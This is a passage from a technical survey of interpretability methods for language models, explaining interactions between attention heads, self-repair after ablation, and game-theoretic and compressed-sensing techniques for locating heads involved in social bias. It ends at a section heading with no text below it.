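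Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, provide related evidence from larger models. They corrupted prompts by deleting, replacing or misspelling words, then moved a hidden state from its clean value towards its corrupted value. A quarter of the way along, a linear approximation predicted the change in the answer's logit well. At the full distance its error was much larger, and several times larger for prompts that the model went on to get wrong than for those it got right. This error reflects the curvature along a single direction, $e = \delta_h + \delta_r$, and

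$$e^\top H e = \delta_h^\top H \delta_h + \delta_r^\top H \delta_r + 2\,\delta_h^\top H \delta_r.$$

Only the last term is an interaction between a head and the rest. The experiment therefore shows that later layers are far from linear over the distance between a clean and a corrupted prompt, but it doesn't show how much of that nonlinearity comes from interactions.

Studies of bias favour minimal edits because larger edits change more than the attribute being studied. But in the two-head model, changing only the applicant's gender leaves the second head's output unchanged, so $\delta_r = 0$ and the interaction term is zero. The interaction appears instead as a difference between prompts, because the sign of the first head's effect depends on the applicant's age. A researcher who uses minimal pairs should therefore check both a head's average effect and how that effect varies with the other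 attributes in the prompt.

Other edits change more than one thing, even when they replace a single word. The gender-bias task in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses the edit described in the first section, which replaces "nurse" with "man" in "The nurse said that". This removes the profession, and it also replaces a word linked to gender by stereotype with one that is gendered by definition. An interaction between two heads on this task could come from either change.

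The formula also implies that an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant, has no interactions, because its second derivatives are zero. The interaction is also zero if the function is affine just on the parallelogram between the four runs, or if it is the sum of one function of the head and another of the rest. This is why the heads' direct contributions to the logits add up once the final normalization is fixed.

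Some of the models that researchers use to test interpretability methods have almost no interactions. Tracr compiles a written program into transformer weights, so the correct explanation of the model is known in advance. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* found interactions near zero in 99 of 129 compiled programs. A method that gives each component a single score could therefore do well on most of these models but fail on a trained model.

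### Several components at once

The interaction term for one head covers everything that bypasses it, so it doesn't identify which other components are involved. To find out, researchers have to ablate components in combination. Write $F(C)$ for the output after ablating a set of components $C$, and $F(\varnothing)$ for the output of the intact model. For two components $A$ and $B$, the *cross-interaction* is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects leave out:

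$$X(A,B) = F(A) + F(B) - F(A,B) - F(\varnothing).$$

For three components, $X$ is what remains of the joint effect after subtracting the three single effects and the three pairwise terms, and higher orders continue in the same way. By this construction, the effect of ablating any set splits exactly:

$$F(\varnothing) - F(C) = \sum_{h \in C} \text{NIE}_h + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq C\\ |T| \ge 2}} X(T).$$

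Each natural effect splits further into a pure effect and an interaction term. For the 26 heads of the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John, the second sum has about 67 million terms, 325 of them pairwise. Researchers therefore need a way to search for the important ones, which the next section covers.

The two kinds of interaction have opposite sign conventions. A positive cross-interaction means that ablating $B$ raises the effect of $A$, whereas a positive interaction term for a single head means that its effect is larger when the rest of the model is on the clean input. Two copies of the same signal, either of which is enough, therefore have a positive cross-interaction and a negative interaction term.

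Cross-interactions between the MLPs of GPT-2 small can be positive or negative. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model favours endings above 32. Ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowers the average logit gap between valid and invalid endings by 0.374, and ablating the one in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, so the cross-interaction is +0.216. The two MLPs partly compensate for each other, so testing them one at a time understates their combined effect. The MLP in layer 0 has negative cross-interactions with each of the next three, between −0.286 and −0.391. This is consistent with the later MLPs using the output of the first, because they have less to contribute once it is ablated.

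### Interactions in the indirect-object circuit

Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped the indirect-object circuit, which performs the task with Mary and John, by ablating heads both singly and in groups. They found backup heads this way, which become important only after other heads are ablated. The circuit is therefore a useful test of whether interaction terms reflect real differences in function.

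*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of clean and counterfactual prompts. Each counterfactual prompt uses the same template as its clean prompt but has new names, none repeated. The output $F$ is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name.

| Head | Role | Pure effect (rank) | Interaction | Natural effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
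| Layer 9, head 9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | −2.281 | +0.294 (12) |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| Layer 8, head 6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.236 | +1.214 (1) |
| Layer 4, head 11 | Previous token | +0.001 (62) | +0.451 | +0.451 (7) |
| Layer 10, head 7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | +0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

The name mover in the first row copies "Mary" to the output. Inserting its clean output into the counterfactual run raises the margin for "Mary" by 2.575, more than for any other head. Replacing its output in the clean run lowers the margin by only 0.294, because other components can make up for most of the loss. For the name mover in the second row, inserting its clean output into the counterfactual run raises the margin, but so does replacing its output in the clean run. Someone who patched only into clean runs would conclude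 that this head lowers the margin for the correct answer.

The S-Inhibition head has the reverse pattern. It directs later heads away from the repeated name, so its output has an effect only if those heads have the right names to choose between. Neither "Mary" nor "John" appears in the counterfactual prompt, which probably explains why inserting the head's output there does almost nothing. In the clean run, this head has the largest natural effect of any head.

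The two rankings differ for most of the circuit. Across its 26 heads, the published values give a rank correlation of about 0.17 between pure and natural effects, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Seven of the eight backup name movers are among the top 16 heads by pure effect, but their ranks by natural effect run from 11 to 128. The nine heads that detect repeated names and pass on their positions rank between 2 and 26 by natural effect, but between 19 and 139 by pure effect. A researcher who kept only the top 26 heads by either score would lose part of one group or most of the other.

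The study also found that ablating all 144 heads lowers the average margin less than ablating only the 26 in the circuit. When every head's output is replaced, no information about the names can reach the last position, so the margin should be close to zero. If ablating 26 heads lowers it further, the remaining 118 must push the model towards the wrong name. Measuring each head's effect separately in the intact model reveals little of this, because the circuit normally outweighs those heads or changes what they do.

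For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompts is larger than the average effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* also examines a known difference between prompts that mention "Mary" first and prompts that mention "John" first, and attributes it mainly to cross-interactions between heads rather than to how each head handles the two orders.

These results come from one unusually well-understood circuit in a small model from 2019. Its heads fall into groups with distinct functions, and interaction terms have similar signs and sizes within most groups. If functions were less clearly divided among the heads, as may well be the case for a social bias, each term would mix several relationships and be much harder to interpret.

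### Self-repair

When researchers ablate a component, later components often compensate for part of its lost effect. This is called *self-repair*, and it is the most studied interaction in language models. It can make a head that is responsible for a bias look as if it isn't.

Wang and colleagues first described this kind of repair in the indirect-object circuit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* later reported that ablating the three name movers lowered the model's margin for the correct name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise kept the margin up, the researchers ablated the name movers again while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response does part of the repair.

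McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model. Ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate, and according to Heimersheim and Nanda the compensation restored about 70% of what was lost. The effect occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so could teach a model to learn backups. McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers reduce the score of the most likely token. When an earlier layer stops promoting that token, these MLPs reduce its score by less, which looks like compensation even though nothing has taken over the missing layer's job.

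Attention heads can do the same. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied heads that lower the logit of a token the model is already about to predict. They ablated the three name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution to the margin changed. Two of these suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. The backup heads instead attend less to a name that the name movers promote, so when the name movers are ablated, the backups attend to it more and raise its logit.

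The partial compensation that Rushing and Nanda measured in Pythia-1B also occurs in other model families and sizes, where it affects many heads in later layers. They traced some of it to normalization and some to a few late MLP neurons, and concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain all of it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the variety comes largely from the way researchers ablate. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two MLP neurons in each that carried just over half of the total effect on the answer. Instead of ablating these core neurons, they changed their activation gradually. On their scale, $\lambda = +1$ is the normal activation, $\lambda = -1$ is the activation on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 is the midpoint. At each step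 they measured how much a later unit $r$ contributed to the correct answer. The contribution was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda.$$

A negative slope means the unit contributes more at every step as the core neurons' signal weakens, whereas the contribution of a backup that switched on only after a failure would stay flat and then rise. Of the 81 later units that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at −1, 0 and +1 predicted the contributions at ±½ with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

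The slope $\gamma_r$ is closely related to an interaction term. It measures how much one component's effect changes with the state of another, and a straight line means this rate is constant. On this account, an ablation reveals an interaction that was already present in the model, not a reaction to the ablation.

The scale also shows how ablation methods can give different amounts of self-repair. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the clean statement and 1 on its counterpart. The midpoint is 2, so setting the activation to zero corresponds to $\lambda = -2$, well past the counterpart's value. For another pair of statements, the same ablation could fall near the midpoint. These differences may explain some of the noise in earlier studies, since a later unit with a fixed slope would appear to compensate by very different amounts.

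Ahmad and colleagues tested one task at one position in the prompt, and chose later units whose output weights favour or suppress words about truth. The response levelled off past $\lambda = -1$, so the linear law holds only over the normal range of activations. They also applied the method to the indirect-object circuit, where seven of the ten heads it could reach followed the law, all with negative slopes. This agrees with *Conditional Co-Ablation*, which found that the backups responded more strongly as more of the name movers were removed. But the other three heads didn't follow the law, and it is too early to say that it covers self-repair in general.

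Normalization's role also seems to vary. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the changes they examined to it. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* held the normalization denominators fixed, the backups kept about 80% of the growth in their effects, which leaves about 20% for normalization in that circuit.

Recovery from a damaged input is different from recovery from an ablated head, although the two can look similar. Garg and Beck found that transformers trained only on clean number sequences could often continue a sequence with corrupted entries. All the models' components were still working, so this ability is not evidence of backup heads.

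### AND and OR structures

Researchers often describe interactions as logic gates. In an AND, a later component needs two signals, and in an OR, either one is enough. Heimersheim and Nanda use these gates to explain why patching in the two directions gives different results. Patching a counterfactual output into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary, while patching a clean output into a counterfactual run tests whether it is sufficient. With an AND, each signal is necessary but neither is sufficient, and with an OR it is the other way round.

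The models from the earlier comparison show how the pure and natural effects distinguish these cases. In the first three rows below, the clean input describes an applicant in the favoured group and the counterfactual describes one in the disfavoured group. The last row compares an older man with a younger woman.

| Model | Pure effect of one head | Natural effect of one head | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
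| Two copies, either is enough (OR) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Two copies, both needed (AND) | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Twelve small contributions | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Product of two signals | −2 | +2 | +4 |

Unlike replacing a head's output with its average, patching in both directions can distinguish between the first two models. It also distinguishes a bias spread thinly over many heads from a duplicated one. As in the earlier comparison, it still doesn't reveal a faulty measurement.

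The two-way search by Chen and colleagues finds duplicates that the standard method, which patches only into clean runs, can miss. In GPT-2 small, removing a set of connections found by the two-way search did more damage than removing an equally large set found by the standard method. Yet the two sets reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well when run on their own, so this common test of an explanation can't show that duplicates are missing. A missed duplicate could keep a bias going after a repair that seemed to work.

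The connections Chen and colleagues labelled AND usually joined heads with different functions in the indirect-object task, while those labelled OR nearly always joined heads with the same function, as one would expect if the labels reflect something real. The number of each type is less informative because it depends on the search method. A greedy search found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and additive connections, but a method that learns which connections to keep found far more additive ones. If the search in clean runs keeps too many connections relative to the other search, some additive ones appear only in the clean-run search and are wrongly labelled AND. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping the same number of connections in both searches, a practical convention that doesn't guarantee correct labels.

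In studies of bias, the labels AND and OR also depend on which input counts as clean. Suppose a model lowers an applicant's score by 1 only when two heads both carry the signal "woman". If the woman's application is the clean input, replacing either signal removes the penalty, so the structure is an AND. If the man's application is the clean input, either head's "man" signal is enough to prevent the penalty, so the same structure is an OR. "Both heads must carry the signal 'woman'" is clearer than either label.

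The sign of an interaction can't fully identify the relationship between two components either. In GPT-2 small, the cross-interaction between the MLPs in layers 1 and 2 was positive because their functions overlap. The cross-interaction between the S-Inhibition head in layer 8 and the negative name mover in layer 10 is also positive, at +0.630, but these heads have opposite effects on the answer. Ablating the S-Inhibition head halves the harm that the negative name mover does, so the positive sign comes from this dependence rather than from overlapping functions.

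A head's interaction term can also misrepresent its role as a backup. Head 10 in layer 10, a backup name mover, has a clearly negative term of −0.368, which suggests that other heads duplicate its work. But its cross-interaction with the three name movers together is only −0.015, too small to distinguish from zero. Head 2 in layer 11 has an interaction term of just +0.002, but its cross-interaction with the three name movers is +0.596. Ablating it raises the margin by 0.359 in the intact model but lowers the margin by 0.237 once the name movers have been ablated. Pairing it with only the strongest name mover doesn't reveal this change, because that cross-interaction is just +0.008.

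*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that this problem can't be solved by better measurements of one component in the intact model. A fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant head, and they differ only after the components it backs up are gone. To see the difference, a researcher can measure head $u$ before and after removing a set $S$. The change in its effect is exactly the sum of all the cross-interactions that include $u$ and at least one member of $S$:

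$$\big[F(S) - F(S \cup \{u\})\big] - \big[F(\varnothing) - F(\{u\})\big] = \sum_{\varnothing \ne R \subseteq S} X(R \cup \{u\}).$$

This requires only four runs however large $S$ is, but the researcher has to know which set to remove.

### Removing interactions or reporting them

Even if interactions distort a single component's score, removing them can exclude heads that contribute to the model's performance. The pure effect leaves out the interaction term, so it measures only what a head's output does when everything else is on the counterfactual input. In the indirect-object circuit, selecting heads by the pure effect would discard the strongest S-Inhibition head and most of the heads that detect the repeated name, even though the model performs worse without them.

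Choosing a milder counterfactual makes the pure and natural effects agree, but in the same circuit it would have hidden these heads completely. Using smaller units isn't guaranteed to solve the problem either, since the neurons in Ahmad and colleagues' study are much smaller than heads and still interact. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* concludes that only a full search over combinations is guaranteed to account for every interaction. Such a search is infeasible in a large model, and the paper recommends treating interactions as findings. Epidemiologists already do this, for example when they study whether one exposure matters more in the presence of another.

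There are also reasons to report only a single score per head. It is easy to compute and compare, and it loses little where interactions are small. Interaction terms vary across prompts and depend on the counterfactual, and a large one may have many possible causes, so reporting one for every head could add noise without explaining anything. Even in the indirect-object circuit, researchers could interpret the terms mainly because years of earlier work had established what the heads do.

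For bias, reporting both effects is still the better choice, because an engineer needs to know what will happen when a head is changed in the running model. The natural effect predicts the result of replacing that head's output alone. The pure effect shows whether the head can produce the difference when the rest of the model runs on the other input. If the two agree, one score may be enough for that pair of inputs. If they differ, the head's score depends on the rest of the model, and the engineer should test the head together with others before deciding that removing it will repair the bias or that leaving it in place is safe.

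## Estimating interactions among many heads

With two heads, a researcher can test all four combinations of present and absent. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 1,024 heads and therefore $2^{1024}$ combinations. Methods from game theory can summarize the effects of these combinations, and methods from signal processing can estimate the largest terms in such a summary from a few thousand runs of the model.

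### A value for every set of heads

Suppose a researcher chooses $n$ heads, keeps a subset $S$ of them and ablates the rest. Let $v(S)$ be the bias that remains. The function $v$ is a *set function* because it assigns a number to every subset of the $n$ heads. $v(S)$ can also be a logit gap or a benchmark score.

The *Harsanyi dividend* of a set, also known as its Möbius term, is the part of its value that smaller sets inside it don't account for:

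$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

For one head and for a pair, this gives

$$m(1) = v(1) - v(\varnothing), \qquad m(12) = v(12) - v(1) - v(2) + v(\varnothing).$$

The dividends of all the sets inside $S$ add up to $v(S)$, so they contain the same information as the original values.

The *Shapley value*, the fair split from the earlier discussion of the two-head model, comes from restoring the heads one at a time and recording how much $v$ changes when head $i$ returns. The average over all orders is

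$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big] = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}.$$

In the two-head model, the gap between the groups is 2 with both heads present and 0 otherwise. The dividend is therefore 0 for each head alone and 2 for the pair. Restoring either head changes the gap by 0 if it is restored first and by 2 if it is restored second, so each head's Shapley value is 1.

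| Model | $v(1)$ | $v(2)$ | $v(12)$ | Dividend of each head | Dividend of the pair | Shapley value of each head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two signals | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Two copies, both needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two copies, either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Two contributions that add | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The Shapley value can't reveal an interaction because it divides each dividend equally among the heads in that dividend's set. In each of the last three models, both heads have a Shapley value of 1/2, although the pair's dividends are 1, −1 and 0 respectively, so more precise estimates wouldn't help. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, prove that, for standard ways of measuring pairwise interactions, a component's Shapley value equals its own effect plus half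 of each pairwise interaction that includes it.

Dividends also miss some differences between models. They are the same, apart from scale, for the product model and the model that needs both copies, so telling these two apart still requires a probe.

### Interaction indices

The interaction between heads $i$ and $j$ depends on which other heads are present. With a set $S$ of other heads in place, it is

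$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

The pair's dividend is this quantity with no other heads present. In a large model that is a strange condition, because a language model with only two working heads may not produce readable text. The cross-interaction from the previous section instead keeps all the other heads and has the opposite sign. Three indices take account of the conditions in between:

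- The *Shapley interaction index* averages $\Delta_{ij}(S)$ over all sets $S$ and gives each size of set the same total weight.
- The *Shapley-Taylor index* gives more weight to small sets. When it stops at pairs, each head keeps its own dividend, and the pairs absorb all the larger interactions.
- *Faith-Shap* chooses scores for heads and pairs so that their sums approximate $v$ as closely as possible. The sums must be exact when all the heads are present and when none are.

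With two heads, all three give the pair its dividend, but they differ when three or more heads interact. Suppose a bias of 1 appears only when three heads are all present, so only the triple has a nonzero dividend.

| Index, up to pairs | Score of each head | Score of each pair | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

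All three indices show pairwise interactions, although no two heads produce any bias by themselves. A positive score for a pair may therefore come from a larger group of heads. The negative scores in the last row correct for the pair scores, which sum to 1.5, and don't mean that any head reduces the bias.

### The cost of testing every combination

The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. The 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7B form 523,776 pairs and 178,433,024 triples. *Attention Pruning* (Dasu, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) reports that one measurement of bias and text quality in Llama-2-7B took about 13 minutes on one graphics card. At that rate, testing every pair would take about 13 years and testing every triple more than 4,000.

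A *greedy search* avoids testing most combinations of heads. It ablates each head in turn, keeps the one with the largest effect ablated, and repeats this with the remaining heads. Finding five heads among 1,024 takes about 5,120 evaluations. A faster version tests each head once and selects the five with the largest effects.

If the effects were additive, both searches would choose the same heads. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, compared the two searches on Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the heads chosen by the full greedy search lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 55.4 percentage points, compared with 47.9 for the lower-compute version. On prompts that ask for swear words, removing the chosen heads cut the number of swear words by 87.5% and 59.9% respectively. Testing heads again after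 each removal can therefore matter, although some of the difference may come from scoring only finished answers.

Neither search is likely to find duplicated signals, but *group ablation* can. It removes a whole block of heads and splits the block into smaller ones only if removing it has an effect. Grouping heads by layer also leaves fewer combinations to test, since 32 layers form only 496 pairs. However, a block can appear unimportant when the effects of its heads cancel out.

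### Recovering a few large interactions

If only a few interactions are large, a researcher can estimate them without testing every combination. The methods below use the Fourier transform of the set function:

$$v(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, \hat v(T), \qquad \hat v(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_S (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S).$$

The sign is positive if $S$ contains an even number of the heads in $T$ and negative if it contains an odd number. In the two-head model, the coefficients are 0.5 for the empty set, −0.5 for each head and 0.5 for the pair. Multiplying a single head's coefficient by −2 gives the average effect of restoring that head when every combination of the other heads is equally likely. In this model, that effect is 1 for each head.

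Dividends follow from these coefficients:

$$m(T) = (-2)^{|T|} \sum_{S \supseteq T} \hat v(S).$$

Converting Fourier coefficients to dividends multiplies them by 4 for a pair of heads and by −32 for a set of five, so small errors in the coefficients can become large errors in the dividends. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the Fourier coefficients first. An earlier method that searched for dividends directly failed in practice because it amplified noise.

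SPEX starts with a structured family of masks, each listing which components to keep and which to remove. The results from one family give the sums of 256 groups of Fourier coefficients, not each coefficient separately. If large interactions are rare, many of these groups contain only one large coefficient.

SPEX next identifies which heads belong to that interaction. It repeats the runs with a fixed set of heads reversed in every mask, removing those that were kept and keeping those that were removed. If heads 3 and 7 interact, reversing only head 3 changes the sign of their coefficient, while reversing both leaves it unchanged. Each repetition therefore shows whether the reversed set contains an odd or even number of the interacting heads.

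SPEX chooses the reversals from an error-correcting code, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals, so it can identify the heads even when noise has flipped a few signs. It does this for three families of masks and uses the interactions found in one family to separate the groups in the others.

With Kang and colleagues' settings, this procedure would need roughly 38,000 evaluations for 1,024 heads. They tested it on words, sentences and image patches, not on heads. In the review "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score one word at a time gave "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, while SPEX detected an interaction between the two words. Kang and colleagues warn that the method can fail if the model doesn't have a small number of dominant interactions.

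### ProxySPEX and its test on heads

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of evaluations about tenfold by using another regularity. When a language model has a large interaction among several inputs, smaller subsets of those inputs usually have large coefficients too. On a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, removing one input from one of the largest interactions left a subset whose coefficient was also among the largest more than 80% of the time.

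ProxySPEX has four steps:

1. Sample random masks that keep each component with probability one half, and run the model with each mask.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to predict the output from the mask. These are small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it.
3. Convert the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients.
4. Keep the largest coefficients and, if it improves the predictions, estimate them again by regression. About 200 were enough in the sentiment and captioning tests.

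A tree that predicts the gap in the two-head model illustrates the conversion. The tree first splits on head 1 and predicts 0 if that head is absent. If head 1 is present, the tree splits on head 2 and predicts 0 if head 2 is absent and 2 if it is present. At each split, the algorithm computes half the sum of the two branches and half their difference. The split on head 2 gives 1 and −1. Combining these with the 0 from the other branch of the split on head 1 gives 0.5 for the empty set, −0.5 for each head and 0.5 for the pair, which are the coefficients above.

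Butler and colleagues also applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the high-school US history section of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used 120 of the section's 231 questions to search for important heads and the other 111 to test the result. They ran separate experiments on layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32, with 96 heads in each group, and left the rest of the model intact.

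For each group of layers, they measured accuracy with 5,000 random sets of heads, setting the output of every removed head to zero. Each evaluation took about 1.7 seconds on one Nvidia H100, so each group took about two and a half hours. They then used the fitted model to choose which heads to keep at three levels of pruning. One baseline was the Lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero and gives each head a single score. The other was the best of 5,000 random sets of the required size.

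In all three groups, the heads chosen by ProxySPEX gave higher test accuracy than those chosen by either baseline at every level of pruning. One possible reason is that some heads carry the same signal. A linear model gives two such heads equal scores and tends to keep both or neither, whereas a model with interactions can keep one and use the remaining place for a different head. However, the test set had only 111 questions, which gives a standard error of nearly 5 points at 60% accuracy, so the consistent ranking is more informative than any single comparison.

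Butler and colleagues also compared how much of the variation in accuracy came from single heads, from interactions within a layer and from interactions across layers. Interactions, especially those within a layer, accounted for a larger share of the variation in deeper layers.

Because the output matrix only adds up the heads' contributions, interactions within a layer must come from later computation. Layer 32 is the last in this model, so its heads can interact only through its MLP, the final normalization and the readout. Finding more interaction within later layers is surprising, because less computation follows them to produce it.

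The experimental setup may explain part of this result. After removing heads, Butler and colleagues divided the outputs of the layer's remaining heads by the fraction kept, so if 16 of the 32 heads remained, they doubled each one's output. One head's contribution thus depended on how many others in its layer were present, even before the output matrix was applied. Accuracy changes only when the model's preferred answer changes, which can create further interactions. Repeating the experiment without the rescaling, and measuring the gap between answer logits instead of accuracy, would show how much of the result comes from the network.

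### Interactions that leave no trace in single heads

ProxySPEX can miss an interaction among heads that have no average effect individually. This happens in the two-head model if masking a head replaces its output with its output for another applicant instead of removing it.

For the older man and younger woman from the previous section, patching one head raises or lowers the score by 2, depending on the other head, so its average effect is zero. Both single-head Fourier coefficients are therefore zero, while the pair's coefficient is 1. A linear regression on the individual heads gives each a coefficient of zero, and their Shapley values are also zero.

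A decision tree has a similar problem. It splits on the head that most reduces the prediction error, but with balanced masks, splitting on either of these heads alone doesn't reduce the error at all. Among 96 heads, the tree would split on one of the two only by chance. SPEX could still find the pair because it doesn't rely on single-head effects, although it would need more evaluations.

Butler and colleagues found in simulations that trees performed poorly on functions made up of ten random five-way interactions with no smaller ones. They didn't test isolated pairs, which should be easier because a tree that happens to split on one member can find the other at the next split. The product model avoids this problem under zero ablation, because each head's coefficient is as large as the pair's. Whether the method can detect a product therefore depends on how the masks ablate a head.

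### When first-order estimates are enough

The compressed-sensing study by Bair and colleagues ignores interactions and still finds heads that matter. It assumes that only a few heads are important for a task and that their effects approximately add up. It then models accuracy as

$$y = \beta_0 + \Phi x + \varepsilon,$$

where each row of $\Phi$ records which heads the researchers removed in one run, $x$ contains one effect per head, and $\varepsilon$ includes noise and all interactions. The Lasso estimates $x$. The masks remove only 1% to 5% of the heads at a time, and the best-performing design removes every head about equally often.

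This method found small sets of heads for mathematics, programming, swearing and rhyming in six Llama and Qwen models, usually with 100 to 200 evaluations. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the top five mathematics heads lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 40.6 points on average, but average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by only one point. Two of those heads accounted for a drop of about 35 points. Keeping the task heads but removing most of the others gave poor results, so the heads are necessary for the task but not sufficient.

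Bair and colleagues also compared their compressed-sensing method with ProxySPEX on this task. Removing the five heads their method selected after 300 evaluations lowered accuracy by 41.1 points, and removing the five ProxySPEX selected after 500 lowered it by 41.9. ProxySPEX was limited to a tenth of its original budget, but it had to search only the 96 heads in layers 14–16, which included the two most important ones, while the compressed-sensing method searched all 1,024.

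The two studies also measured different things. For mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, the compressed-sensing method removes 2% of heads in each run, so a given pair is removed together in one run out of 2,500. In 100 runs, most pairs are never removed together. The method therefore estimates the effect of removing one head from a nearly intact model. The ProxySPEX masks remove half of the heads in a group, so each pair is removed together in about 1,250 of the 5,000 runs.

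First-order estimates should be enough to locate heads when only a few matter and removing each one has a visible effect. This holds even when two heads are both needed, although adding their scores would overstate the joint effect. First-order estimates are less reliable for duplicate heads. If the masks rarely remove both copies, neither appears to matter. With masks that remove half of the heads, even a linear regression gives each copy a score of one half, so the choice of masks can matter as much as the choice of regression model. Estimating interactions is more useful for removing many heads at once or predicting the effect of an untested combination.

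### Dependence on the baseline and the metric

Interaction scores can change with the value that replaces a head's output. In both models with two copies, average ablation reduces the pair's dividend to zero, so it hid the difference between the models in the earlier comparison. The choice of replacement value mattered less for locating mathematics heads. Accuracy fell by 36.3 points when Bair and colleagues replaced the top five heads' outputs with averages, and by 40.6 points when they used zeros.

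The choice of output can also create or hide an interaction. In the two-head model, an older man scores +1 with both heads, 0 with either one and −1 with neither. The pair's dividend is 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 0, so the heads appear additive for this applicant. An older woman scores −1 with both heads, 0 with either one and −1 with neither, which gives a dividend of −2. The interaction in the gap comes entirely from the disfavoured group, so a researcher who examined only favoured applicants would miss it.

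Like Cramér's $V$ in the study of CLIP, metrics that take absolute values can make heads appear to interact when they don't. Suppose women score 0.1 lower than men, and removing either of two heads raises women's scores by 0.1. Removing one head closes the gap, and removing both puts women 0.1 ahead. The heads' effects on the signed gap add up, but the absolute gap goes from 0.1 to 0 and back to 0.1. Dasu and colleagues' measure sums the absolute differences between each subgroup's average and the overall average, so it can produce this effect.

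Damaged text can also look like an interaction between heads. If removing either of two heads leaves the text readable but removing both turns it into nonsense, a metric may record a large drop in bias only for the pair. Alam (2026) found in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* that ablating one set of heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the measured rate of unfair answers by 0.127. But 31% of the model's answers had become impossible to classify, and Alam attributes the apparent improvement to this damage. Any estimate of interactions in bias therefore needs a separate check on text quality for every mask.

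Some studies estimate interactions without using the model's output. Bouchaffra, for example, computed entropy terms and identified them as Harsanyi dividends, but these terms describe statistical dependence between heads, not their joint effect on an answer. The formula for pairs also has the opposite sign from the paper's own definition of a dividend. As a result, a head that shares more information with others receives a higher importance score, when the definition would give it a lower one. This difference would change which heads to prune.

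### Second-order attributions

Most interaction indices treat a pair symmetrically, but one head may affect another's role and not vice versa. Baniecki and colleagues measure such effects with *meta-attributions*. They start with any method that gives component $i$ a score and treat that score as a set function of the other components. The Shapley value of component $j$ in this function measures how much $j$ contributes to the score of $i$.

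In the two-head model, the first head's Shapley value is 0 without the second head and 1 with it. The second head's meta-attribution to the first is therefore 1, and the first head has no effect of its own. Swapping the two heads gives the same result, as it always does when the original scores are Shapley values. Other scoring methods can give asymmetric results. For the function $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$, a gradient-based method assigns one third of the interaction to $x_2$'s influence on $x_1$'s score and two thirds to $x_1$'s influence on $x_2$'s score.

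Some older second-order methods mix interactions into a component's own effect. For the same function, applying the Shapley value twice adds a quarter of the interaction to $x_1$'s own effect, while meta-attributions separate the two. Meta-attributions can still have the same limitations as the original scores. For example, direct attribution gives both heads in the two-head model a score of zero whichever heads are present, so its meta-attributions are zero too.

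Baniecki and colleagues applied the method to words, image patches and concepts in image generators. Applying it to heads could show which earlier heads control a later head's direct contribution to a biased answer. The researchers compute exact values for fewer than 20 components and use sampling or regression for more, so a study of 1,024 heads would have to approximate the values or first select a smaller group of heads. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) continues the work on such approximations.

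### Applications to social bias

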